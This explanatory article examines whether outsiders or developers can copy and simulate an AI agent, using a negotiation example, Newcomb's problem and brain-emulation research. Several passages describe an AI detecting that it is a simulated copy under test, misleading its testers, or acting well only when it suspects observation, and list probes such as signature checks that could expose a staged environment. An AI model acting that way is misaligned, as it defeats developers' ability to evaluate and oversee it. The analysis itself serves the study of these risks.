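# Could an AI be simulated by an outside party, and why does it matter for AI risk?

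## What it means to simulate an agent from outside

Because an AI agent is a program, anyone who has its files can run a second copy, give it any inputs they like, watch what it does, and use the result when they deal with the original. Philosophers and game theorists have studied agents in roughly this position for decades, mostly through thought experiments about predictors and duplicates. Simulation matters for AI risk because an AI may be unable to tell whether it is the original or a copy. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, might behave well in case it is a copy being tested. An outsider might also exploit the same uncertainty to manipulate an AI that was otherwise doing its job.

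Suppose a manufacturer is about to buy parts from a supplier that uses an AI negotiator, and has obtained the negotiator's code and weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training). The night before the talks, the manufacturer's engineers run a copy on their own servers, tell it that the talks have begun, and offer $80 a unit. The copy counters at $95 and settles at $88. The engineers wipe its memory before each new run, so each negotiation looks to the copy like the only one. They try opening at $70, then threatening to walk out, then inventing a rival bid. After a few hundred runs, they know that the negotiator will accept $81 if the threat comes right after its second counter-offer, and in the morning they follow that script with the real one.

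*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a case in which the AI's maker wants it to be simulated. Alice has $100,000 in the bank and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. An honest assistant would earn $50,000, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and steal all $150,000, so Alice doesn't use it and nobody earns anything. To win her as a customer, Bobble shares part of the source code. For $7,000, Alice can then hire a programmer to run a copy of the assistant in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and see whether it steals. The paper assumes that the AI either doesn't learn that it is being simulated or can't react to it. The manufacturer's plan needs the same assumption, because a negotiator that recognised the simulation could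 hold out for $95 in every run and mislead the engineers.

Simulating an agent means running a copy of its decision process on chosen inputs. The simulator is the party that runs the copy and chooses the inputs. The copy doesn't have to be exact if it is detailed enough to give the same outputs, so a rewrite of the program in another language can count. "The copy" always means the simulated instance, not the instance whose actions take effect in the real situation. If an agent acts partly at random, the copy must give each output with the same probability as the agent would. A single run then gives only one sample, but the simulator can run the copy many times to estimate the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions work by Chen and colleagues on a leader who simulates a follower repeatedly to learn how it will respond.

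### Statistics, proofs and staged environments

The manufacturer had other ways to prepare. It could have collected the negotiator's last five hundred deals and fitted a formula that gives the final price from the opening offer. That is statistical prediction from past behaviour, and it can be accurate without anything like the negotiator running anywhere. Sometimes a predictor needs no record of the agent's behaviour at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses cases in which a medical condition and a pattern of behaviour share a common cause, so that a doctor who finds the condition could bet on the behaviour. A formula does badly on anything new, though. If the negotiator has never faced an invented rival bid, its past deals hold little about how it would react, whereas a copy reacts to the new input as the original would. And an agent facing a statistician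 with a crude formula need not wonder whether it is itself the thing inside the formula, because nothing in there deliberates. (Whether a near-perfect formula could stay that crude is in dispute.)

Someone with the source code can also try to work out what a program will do without running it. The best-known example concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein et al., 2014) shows that programs of this kind cooperate with each other, although one would expect them to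 get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. It also shows that no defector can exploit them.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if sentence S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate, which would make S true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs therefore cooperate, although neither has run the other.

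*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies programs that run their opponents. If two such programs meet, A runs B, which runs A, and so on until the computer hangs. Levine explains that the chain will end if each program has a small probability of acting without simulating the other. For today's AI systems, running the program looks much easier than working out what it will do without running it. Levine points out that even the engineers who design these systems often can't understand their thought process except by reading the text a model produces while it reasons, and a model produces that text only when someone runs it.

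The manufacturer could instead have invited the real negotiator to sham talks, with actors across the table and no parts for sale. People do this to each other in police stings and unannounced fire drills. A sham involves only one agent, which may well remember the episode afterward. Simulation adds a second instance, so the supplier's negotiator, on its own server, took no part in the several hundred rehearsals and remembers none of them. With AI the two methods are usually combined, since a copy needs inputs and the simulator has to make them up. An agent that suspects a sham is unsure what the world around it is like, while an agent that suspects it has a copy may know exactly what the world is like but be unsure whether it is the original or the copy.

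### Newcomb's problem

A predictor is a party that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The standard puzzle about dealing with one is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all of this when you choose.

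| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever was predicted. The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. Newcomb himself would have taken only the one box, according to Wolpert and Benford (2010) in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* Benford, who had worked with him, recalls his reason as "why fight a God-like being?"

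Two theories of rational choice turn these intuitions into calculations. Both use expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, and they differ over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, given everything it indicates about the world. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. Learning that you are about to one-box would then make you 99% confident that the million is there, and learning that you are about to two-box would make you 99% confident that it isn't:

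- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent that follows EDT one-boxes. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Your choice can't change a prediction that has already been made, so the probability *q* that the million is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. A CDT agent therefore two-boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

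One-boxers point out that they end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who gets the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also concede that it may be rational to turn yourself into someone who one-boxes beforehand, even though two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are in front of you. Wolpert and Benford think the two camps are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how the prediction depends on the choice, and you fix the choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes the prediction, and you choose independently of it. They prove that nobody can play both games at once. That seems right, but someone facing the boxes still has to decide which game they are playing.

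Tossing a coin to decide doesn't help you beat the predictor. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Scott Aaronson supposes that you one-box with probability *p* and that the predictor fills the box with the same probability. Your expected payoff is then $1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*), which is highest when you always one-box (*p* = 1).

The puzzle doesn't explain how the predictor makes its prediction, which has led some people to suspect that the scenario is incoherent. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest studying AI agents partly because these details can be specified for them. A predictor that has an agent's program can run it in front of two mock boxes and record what it takes. Aaronson argues that the agent deliberating might then be the predictor's copy.

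### Not knowing which instance one is

A person can know everything about the world and still not know where in it they are. The philosopher John Perry imagined an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a detailed account of the library and a biography of himself, but however much he reads, he cannot yet say "I am Rudolf Lingens" or "this is aisle five". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses the case to show why philosophers speak of self-location, since Lingens has a description of the world but doesn't know his own place in it.

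The negotiator can end up in the same state. Suppose two instances start at the same time, one on the supplier's server with a connection to the real talks and one on the manufacturer's server. Both receive the same instructions and the same first message, an offer of $70 a unit. Even if each instance knows from its instructions that there are two of them and what each is connected to, it cannot tell from its inputs which one it is. This is called self-locating uncertainty. Because both instances run the same process on the same inputs, they will reach the same conclusions, leaving aside any randomness.

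How confident should each be that it is the original? Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, answers one half. He argues for it by way of a man called Al. Researchers put Al to sleep, make a duplicate of him, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads they let only Al wake up, and if it lands tails they let only the duplicate wake up. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 10%. Now let *p* be the probability Al would give to being Al if both of them had woken. If he then learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his probability for heads would become

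0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)).

This equals 10% only when *p* is one half. If he had been 90% sure of being Al, it would be 50%, and just waking up would have given him a good deal of evidence about a coin he never saw.

Elga admits that this is the controversial part. Someone who trusts his memories of being Al will reply that waking up *is* evidence about the coin, and that denying this assumes the even split from the start. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to such principles more generally. He thinks they usually confuse risk with uncertainty, treating unknown odds as if they were known to be equal, and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical situations.

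If Elga is right, an agent that knows of 999 copies with exactly its present inputs should put the probability of being the original at one in a thousand. But his principle covers only instances that exist in the same world. It doesn't support even odds between being an ordinary person and being a brain in a vat, because those are different possible worlds, and evidence can favour one over the other. Likewise, an AI would need some reason to believe that its copies exist before it could include them in the calculation.

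### Who might run the copy

Four kinds of simulator come up in the literature and in practice, and they need and want different things.

- A predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, needs a version of the agent good enough to get one particular choice right, and it wants to arrange the situation to fit that choice before the agent makes it.
- A counterpart in a deal or a conflict needs the agent's code and weights, which may be hard to get, along with a convincing imitation of the coming encounter. It wants to find out whether it can trust the agent, or how far it can push it.
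- The AI's own developer already has the code and weights and can wipe the copy's memory between runs, so what it mainly needs is a test that the model will not recognise as one. It wants to know how the model will behave when its actions count.
- A distant or future party needs enough information to rebuild the agent, or agents like it, plus the computing power to run them and an agent that takes the possibility seriously. It wants to influence what the original does in a place or time that it cannot otherwise reach.

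Elga's title comes from a case close to the last of these. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. It says that they have made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, who is reading the same message at the same moment. They will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. The real Dr. Evil is out of their reach, but he can no longer be sure that he is the real one, and Elga endorses the reasoning that leads him to surrender. Kovařík and colleagues note that the threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about what happens in the real world, even if that agent is the copy. They think it would be natural for a designer to build an AI that way.

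## Why an AI can be copied and run while a human cannot

To duplicate Dr. Evil, the Philosophy Defense Force would have had to read the state of his brain from a great distance and build a second body with a brain in the same state, all without his noticing. Nobody knows how to do any part of that. The manufacturer's engineers only had to copy some files to duplicate the supplier's AI negotiator. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that most humans never face a copy of themselves, whereas copying is normal for software. Two people might easily send near-identical copies of one commercial agent to bargain with each other.

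A simulator needs more than the files, though, and today's AI systems meet some of the requirements much better than others.

| The simulator needs | AI model | Living human |
|---|---|---|
| The full mechanism | Weights and code, stored as files | No complete map of any human brain exists |
| Its current state | Saved text and notes | No method reads it out neuron by neuron |
| Control of all inputs | Inputs arrive as data | Inputs arrive through a body |
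| A memory reset | Delete the text and start again | Not possible |
| Repeatable trials | Any number from the same starting point | Each trial changes the person |
| An affordable run | About the cost of running the original | A machine far larger than today's supercomputers, if anyone had the data |

### Running the copy

A language model consists of its weights and a fairly short program for combining them with an input. Anyone who has both has the full mechanism and can run it without understanding it. The engineers in the example may have no idea why the negotiator gives way after its second counter-offer, but the copy on their servers does so for the same reason as the one on the supplier's.

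A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but the text it is given changes. That text includes its instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes it saved in earlier sessions. Saving the text captures the negotiator's state at, say, three o'clock on the second day of talks. A million words take up about six megabytes. A second instance of the model, given the same text, can carry on from the same point.

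Kovařík and colleagues argue that an AI agent perceives its environment only through a stream of bits, so a simulator can in principle reproduce that stream exactly. They are responding to the view that a mind could always tell, perhaps from its own conscious experience, that it was not in a simulation. Whether or not that is true of humans, they see no important difference between how a computer runs an agent in a real environment and in a fake one.

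Resetting an AI agent's memory is so easy that a company might do it for its customers' sake. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a car with an AI that takes over when the driver falls asleep and then keeps no record of it, which spares the driver embarrassment and a higher insurance premium. The manufacturer's engineers reset the agent's memory between rehearsals so they could change one word of an offer and keep everything else the same. They couldn't do this with a human negotiator, who would remember the first offer when hearing the second.

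Running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights. As a rule of thumb, each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes takes two operations for every weight in use, one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ for a negotiation of 10,000 tokens. A copy does the same arithmetic with the same weights, so it costs about the same to run on the same hardware. Training takes far more computation, roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text. Training this model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as three billion negotiations. The simulator does not have to repeat the training, because the weights already contain the result.

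If one negotiation costs the supplier $2 in computing, 300 rehearsals cost the manufacturer about $600. The manufacturer earns that back on the first 86 units it buys at $81 rather than $88.

### Open and closed models

The manufacturer could easily have downloaded the files if the model was open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send in text and receive the model's replies.

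The best models are closed, but the open ones are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2.

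The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions are not publicly available, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for Epoch's figure, the lag is closer to eight months.

The lag measures how much progress someone gives up, currently a few months, by deploying an open-weight agent that anyone they deal with can also run. It doesn't measure how long it will take outsiders to simulate today's closed models. After four months, outsiders can get a model about as capable as GPT-5.5 was, but it has different weights and might settle at a different price in the same negotiation. They might never be able to run GPT-5.5 itself, because its weights could stay secret forever.

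Keeping a model's weights closed also gives only limited protection against simulation. Suppose the supplier built its negotiator on a closed model that anyone can rent. The manufacturer can rent the same model, give it a guess at the supplier's instructions, and rehearse the negotiation as often as it likes. These rehearsals use the same weights as the supplier's negotiator, although the manufacturer can't inspect them or be sure that the developer hasn't changed the model recently. The developer may also notice the rehearsals and stop them. But the supplier is then protected mainly by the secrecy of its instructions, which may be only a page of quickly written text.

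### Randomness

Even if a simulator has all the right files, the copy may act differently from the original. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. The draws come from a routine that starts from a number called a seed. Someone who knew the seed and reproduced the rest of the set-up exactly could replay the draws, but a counterpart in a negotiation will almost never know the seed.

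So the engineers fall back on repeated runs. Suppose that they put 100 fresh copies of an agent into the same Prisoner's Dilemma and that 93 cooperate. Their best estimate of the chance that the original will cooperate is 93%, with a standard error of

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 100) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. The usual rule of thumb doubles this to get a 95% interval, from about 88% to 98%. (Wilson's formula, which works better for rates near 100%, gives 86% to 97%.) With 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to half a point. But beyond some number of runs, greater precision hardly matters, because the engineers still can't tell whether the real encounter will be one of the seven in a hundred where the agent defects. An agent might even randomise deliberately, which changes how it fares in bargaining.

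Rare behaviour is harder to detect. When deciding whether to hire Bobble's assistant, Alice might run 100 copies and see no theft. An assistant that steals one time in a thousand would pass that test about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Alice can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the theft rate is below about 3%. That is enough for her decision, because even at 3% her expected gain is $21,250 (0.97 × $25,000 − 0.03 × $100,000), well above the $7,000 for the programmer. If the AI could do something irreversible to a great many people, 100 runs without misbehaviour would provide little reassurance.

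Even when the software is set to always take the most likely token, the same input will sometimes produce different text, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that run AI models split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. This usually doesn't affect the text. But when two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

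Engineers can fix the order of the sums, though this slows the runs somewhat. If they don't, repeated runs will measure this noise along with the deliberate randomness. A more serious problem is a copy that differs systematically from the original, for instance because the simulator compressed the weights to fit on cheaper hardware. A thousand runs of that copy would give a precise estimate of its own behavior, which may not match the original's. *How far behind are open models* raises a similar worry about outside companies that host open models, since a degraded version could make a model look worse than it is.

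### Long histories and a live world

An agent's behavior depends on the records it has accumulated as well as on its model. After three months in the job, the supplier's negotiator might have notes on every customer, a few thousand emails, and an instruction from last Tuesday not to go below $84 until the end of the quarter. These records would fit on a memory stick, but the manufacturer doesn't have them. Without them, the engineers are rehearsing against the negotiator as it was on its first day.

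Someone who has an agent's history is in a much better position to simulate it than the manufacturer. A company that has logged everything its agent read and wrote can start a copy with the real record up to just before a decision, then change the next message and see what the copy does. The company only has to invent what comes after that point.

The more an agent interacts with the world, the more the simulator has to invent. Kovařík and colleagues give an easy case, in which two donors each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. Each gives a trusted third party a program that takes a list of numbers recording what the two programs chose in earlier simulated rounds and returns the amount to donate, up to $100,000. Assuming that the third party's computer has no security holes, Kovařík and colleagues are confident that neither program could tell whether its output would move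 any money. If the agents instead had to send the donations themselves from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a replica of each bank's website, with the right transactions in the right accounts. Kovařík and colleagues find it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with the amount of interaction, and they leave the details to future work.

A capable agent might always be able to pick some random experiment that would expose the simulation. It could look up an obscure web page, or ask the bank to sign a fresh random number with its secret key, which a forger couldn't do. The simulator can let the copy read the real internet while blocking what it sends, and can replace the public key that the copy uses to check the bank's signature. But the simulator has to anticipate each experiment, while the agent only has to find one that the simulator missed. There seems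 to be no general answer to who would win. The simulator probably wins if the agent sees only a short exchange of text, but may well lose if the agent has spent weeks among real bank accounts and websites. Developers face the same difficulty when they test their own models.

### The state of brain emulation

A person's private history and complicated surroundings would also be hard to reproduce, but anyone trying to run a copy of a person would get stuck earlier, on emulating the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides this task into recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model that runs. It defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal processes that cause it, down to some chosen level of detail.

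Researchers map a brain's wiring by preserving the brain chemically, cutting it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, photographing the slices under an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. They have done this for the whole nervous system of a roundworm with about 300 neurons and for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest human sample is a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of its neurons.

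Researchers also need recordings of the brain at work, not just a wiring map, because electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the roundworm's neurons. Researchers published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, but today's models reproduce only some of its basic behaviours. It remains unclear which biological details a faithful emulation would have to include.

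Computing power is less of an obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's companion website, estimates that a human-scale simulation would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is about 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, on which researchers have run a model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. It is harder to know what to put into the model. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall toward $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $86 billion.

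The cost of mapping brains has been falling quickly, and people in the field have become more optimistic. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the report's authors recalls a 2023 estimate that checking a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. He now sees a way to produce the whole map in about five years for $100 million, and he expects the first human emulation within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away".

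Some projects aim for less than an emulation. In November 2026, Stanford announced a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the plan and notes doubts about its feasibility. The main method, functional MRI, measures blood flow and oxygen, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it too coarse for emulation because it can't resolve individual neurons. A model like this might forecast patterns of brain activity, but it would not contain the memories and habits that shape a particular person's decisions.

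The mapping methods that show individual synapses work on dead tissue, so a simulator who used them would get a copy of a person only after that person had died. That would be too late to predict the person's decisions, so the copy couldn't be used to fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Copying an AI's files doesn't damage them, so an AI can be copied while it is still making decisions.

### Does physics forbid copying a person?

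An emulation of a person would be a program, and its owner could copy, reset and rerun it like any other. Missing technology may be the only obstacle to simulating humans, but Aaronson suggests a deeper one in his essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any procedure for perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depend on microscopic quantum details of the brain, nobody could copy those details exactly, and a duplicate might choose differently from the original. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying an AI, because the bits in a computer's memory are built to be read without being disturbed.

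The argument depends on the brain amplifying tiny quantum events into different decisions, and Aaronson doesn't claim to know that it does. In *Scott Aaronson on free will*, a 2013 online discussion, he says the answer might come from studying how microscopic noise affects sodium-ion channels, the pores that help neurons fire. He doesn't think introspection could settle the question. The idea appeals to him partly because, if minds couldn't be copied, a family of puzzles would not arise, including Newcomb's problem and the question of how to count one's duplicates.

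Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, objected in the same discussion that the puzzles would remain for minds that can be copied, such as AIs or "mockups" of humans good enough to fool their close friends. He also asked how Aaronson could know that he was the biological original and not one of the mockups. Aaronson granted that he couldn't prove it, but replied that a program that someone could run backwards, run in encrypted form, or work out on an abacus might have no conscious experience. If so, perhaps one shouldn't count such programs among the things one might be.

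Another participant pointed out that he isn't a perfect copy of himself from one moment to the next. This seems to me the more serious problem for prediction if it goes unanswered.

A simulator only needs to reproduce a person's outputs, not the exact quantum state of their brain. Most people who one-box on Monday would presumably one-box on Tuesday, even though their brains have changed in countless microscopic ways. Aaronson's suggestion would matter most for close decisions, where a little noise could change the result, and even then a simulator could try to estimate the probability of each choice.

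### Predicting people without copying them

Researchers have recently tried to predict individuals with language models, which requires no brain data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 81% of the time. The model matched their answers 69% of the time, which is 85% as often as they matched themselves. When the model had only demographic facts, it matched them 71% as often as they matched themselves. In economic games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, the interviews gave no clear advantage over the demographic facts.

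Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans whose extensive personal data they already had, and compared each person's answers with those of a language model given that data. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between person and model averaged about 0.2. The detailed data helped predict how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answers.

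Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate why such models fall short with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. A copy of an AI, however, contains everything the original would draw on. The survey results also show that even a predictor that knew exactly what someone answered two weeks ago would get almost a fifth of today's answers wrong.

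### Newcomb-like situations among humans

It may not matter much that humans can't be copied and run, because rough prediction may be enough. Some decision theorists argue that people constantly face predictors, because they involuntarily reveal how they will decide. We judge each other's trustworthiness from faces, tone of voice and reputation, and use those judgements to decide whom to hire, marry or lend money to. The judgements are often wrong, but in Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is barely better than chance.

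Everyday payoffs are less lopsided, however. Suppose a stranger is deciding whether to lend you $5,000 for a project. You will make $4,000 if you repay her and $9,000 if you keep the money, and she can't force you to repay. She lends only if she thinks you will repay, and she judges people correctly with probability *a*, whether they are honest or not. Your expected gain is $4,000 × *a* if you are someone who repays and $9,000 × (1 − *a*) if you aren't, so being honest is better for you only if *a* is above 9/13, or about 69%. It's an open question whether people can judge strangers that well, although a friend of many years might.

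The basis of the prediction also matters. If the lender looks only at profession, and lends to teachers because they usually repay, she may be right well over 69% of the time. But if you know that you are a teacher and that she looks at nothing else, your decision whether to repay gives you no further evidence about whether she will lend. EDT then agrees with CDT that you should keep the money. Her accuracy creates a Newcomb-like problem only if her prediction is based on something that is still correlated with your choice after you account for everything you know about yourself.

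People can only partly predict one another. A lender may sense that you are habitually honest, and that habit affects what you later do with the money. But she can't sense an argument for defaulting that first occurs to you on the way home. A copy of an AI borrower, given the same inputs, would go through that argument too.

Humans also have reasons to be honest that don't involve prediction. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that many game theorists explain human cooperation by repetition: we are likely to meet the same people again, and cheating them now will hurt us later. A CDT agent can reason this way too. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI agent that deals with a stranger once and then has its memory wiped. If the stranger has the agent's weights, the only thing that might reward honesty is the simulation the stranger has already run.

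## The argument that you may be the copy inside the predictor

Suppose the predictor forecasts your choice by running a copy of you. The copy chooses while the opaque box is still empty, and the predictor puts in $1,000,000 only if the copy takes that box alone. If you might be the copy, your choice might determine whether the money goes in. This challenges the usual case for two-boxing, which is that your choice can't change what is in the boxes because the predictor filled them before you chose.

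Aaronson published this argument on his blog in November 2005. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, set out much the same idea, and mentioned that the philosophy journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. With the assumptions spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A predictor can forecast people's choices very reliably only by simulating them.
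2. The copy's situation seems to it just as the original's does, so you can't tell which of the two you are.
3. The copy wants the original to win as much money as possible.
4. The copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.
5. So, for all you know, taking one box will cause the original to get $1,000,000, and at worst it will cost the original $1,000. You should take one box.

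Neal thinks this also answers an argument of Nozick's for two-boxing, in which a friend can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both, so you might as well do that even though you can't hear him. Neal replies that if you are the copy, the friend may not exist. If he does exist and understands the situation, he will tell you to take one box, presumably because he can't be sure that he isn't simulated too.

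*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, by a mathematics student who arrived at the argument independently, proposes it as a way for CDT agents to one-box. A reader objected that a theory on which a choice affects an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. But no effect here comes before its cause. The predictor scans the original, the copy chooses, the predictor fills the box or doesn't, and then the original chooses. Neal, who joined the discussion, compared the agent to someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Someone with that kind of uncertainty about who they are can still reason about causes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, add that each instance influences either the prediction or the real choice, never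 both, whereas in theories such as FDT the agent treats its choice as settling both.

### "You-complete" prediction

Aaronson supports the first premise by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He counts a perfect simulation of you as you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He then claims that predicting whether you will one-box is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you. The phrase plays on "NP-complete", the computer science term for a problem in the class NP for which a fast solution method would yield one for every other problem in the class.

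His example is a person who stands in front of the boxes, resents the predictor, and is reminded of Andrew, a smug counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told him off for hiding candy bars under the bed. The person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this choice, the predictor had to know which memory would come up and what the person would do with it. The person could have tied his choice to any other memory or feeling, so a predictor that never fails must be able to foresee all of them.

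One reader of the post objected that the predictor only has to forecast the choice of box, for which a small part of the brain might be enough. Another doubted that people can base a decision on just any aspect of their experience, since their powers of computation are limited. Aaronson answered that the predictor must predict both your choice and whatever that choice might depend on, and so must create another instance of you at least for the moment when you choose. This is weaker than his original claim that the predictor must have "literally a copy of you", but the argument only needs a copy that shares the thoughts you have in front of the boxes.

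The letter-counting example shows that a predictor can't be right about everyone unless it can follow very odd trains of thought, but it doesn't show that predicting you in particular takes a simulation. If you have been a committed one-boxer for ten years and decide in two seconds, a short questionnaire might be enough to predict your choice.

### How likely you have to be the copy

Let *p* be your credence that you are the copy. If you are, one-boxing gets the original $1,000,000 more than two-boxing would, whatever the original goes on to do. If you are the original, one-boxing costs you $1,000. A CDT agent that cares about the original's winnings therefore takes one box if

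*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,

which means that *p* must be above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%.

| Credence that you are the copy | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$900 |
| 0.1% | $1 |
| 1% | $9,010 |
| 25% | $249,250 |
| 50% | $499,500 |

If you know that there is exactly one copy and follow Elga in splitting your credence evenly, one-boxing gains you $499,500 over two-boxing. The student's post also starts from even odds, and treats the other instance as equally likely to take one box or both. On those assumptions, one-boxing wins $750,250 on average and two-boxing wins $250,750, which is the same difference.

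The right credence that you are the copy is less obvious if the predictor sometimes works without one. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it runs a copy of you and fills the box according to the copy's choice. When you face the boxes, you might reason that you would have found yourself there however the coin landed, so tails still has probability 1/2. If it landed tails, you are equally likely to be the original or the copy, so the probability that you are the copy is 1/4. Or you might reason that you are equally likely to be any of three instances (the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy), which makes the probability 1/3. Philosophers have argued about this for decades as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Both numbers are hundreds of times higher than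 the threshold, so it doesn't matter here which is right.

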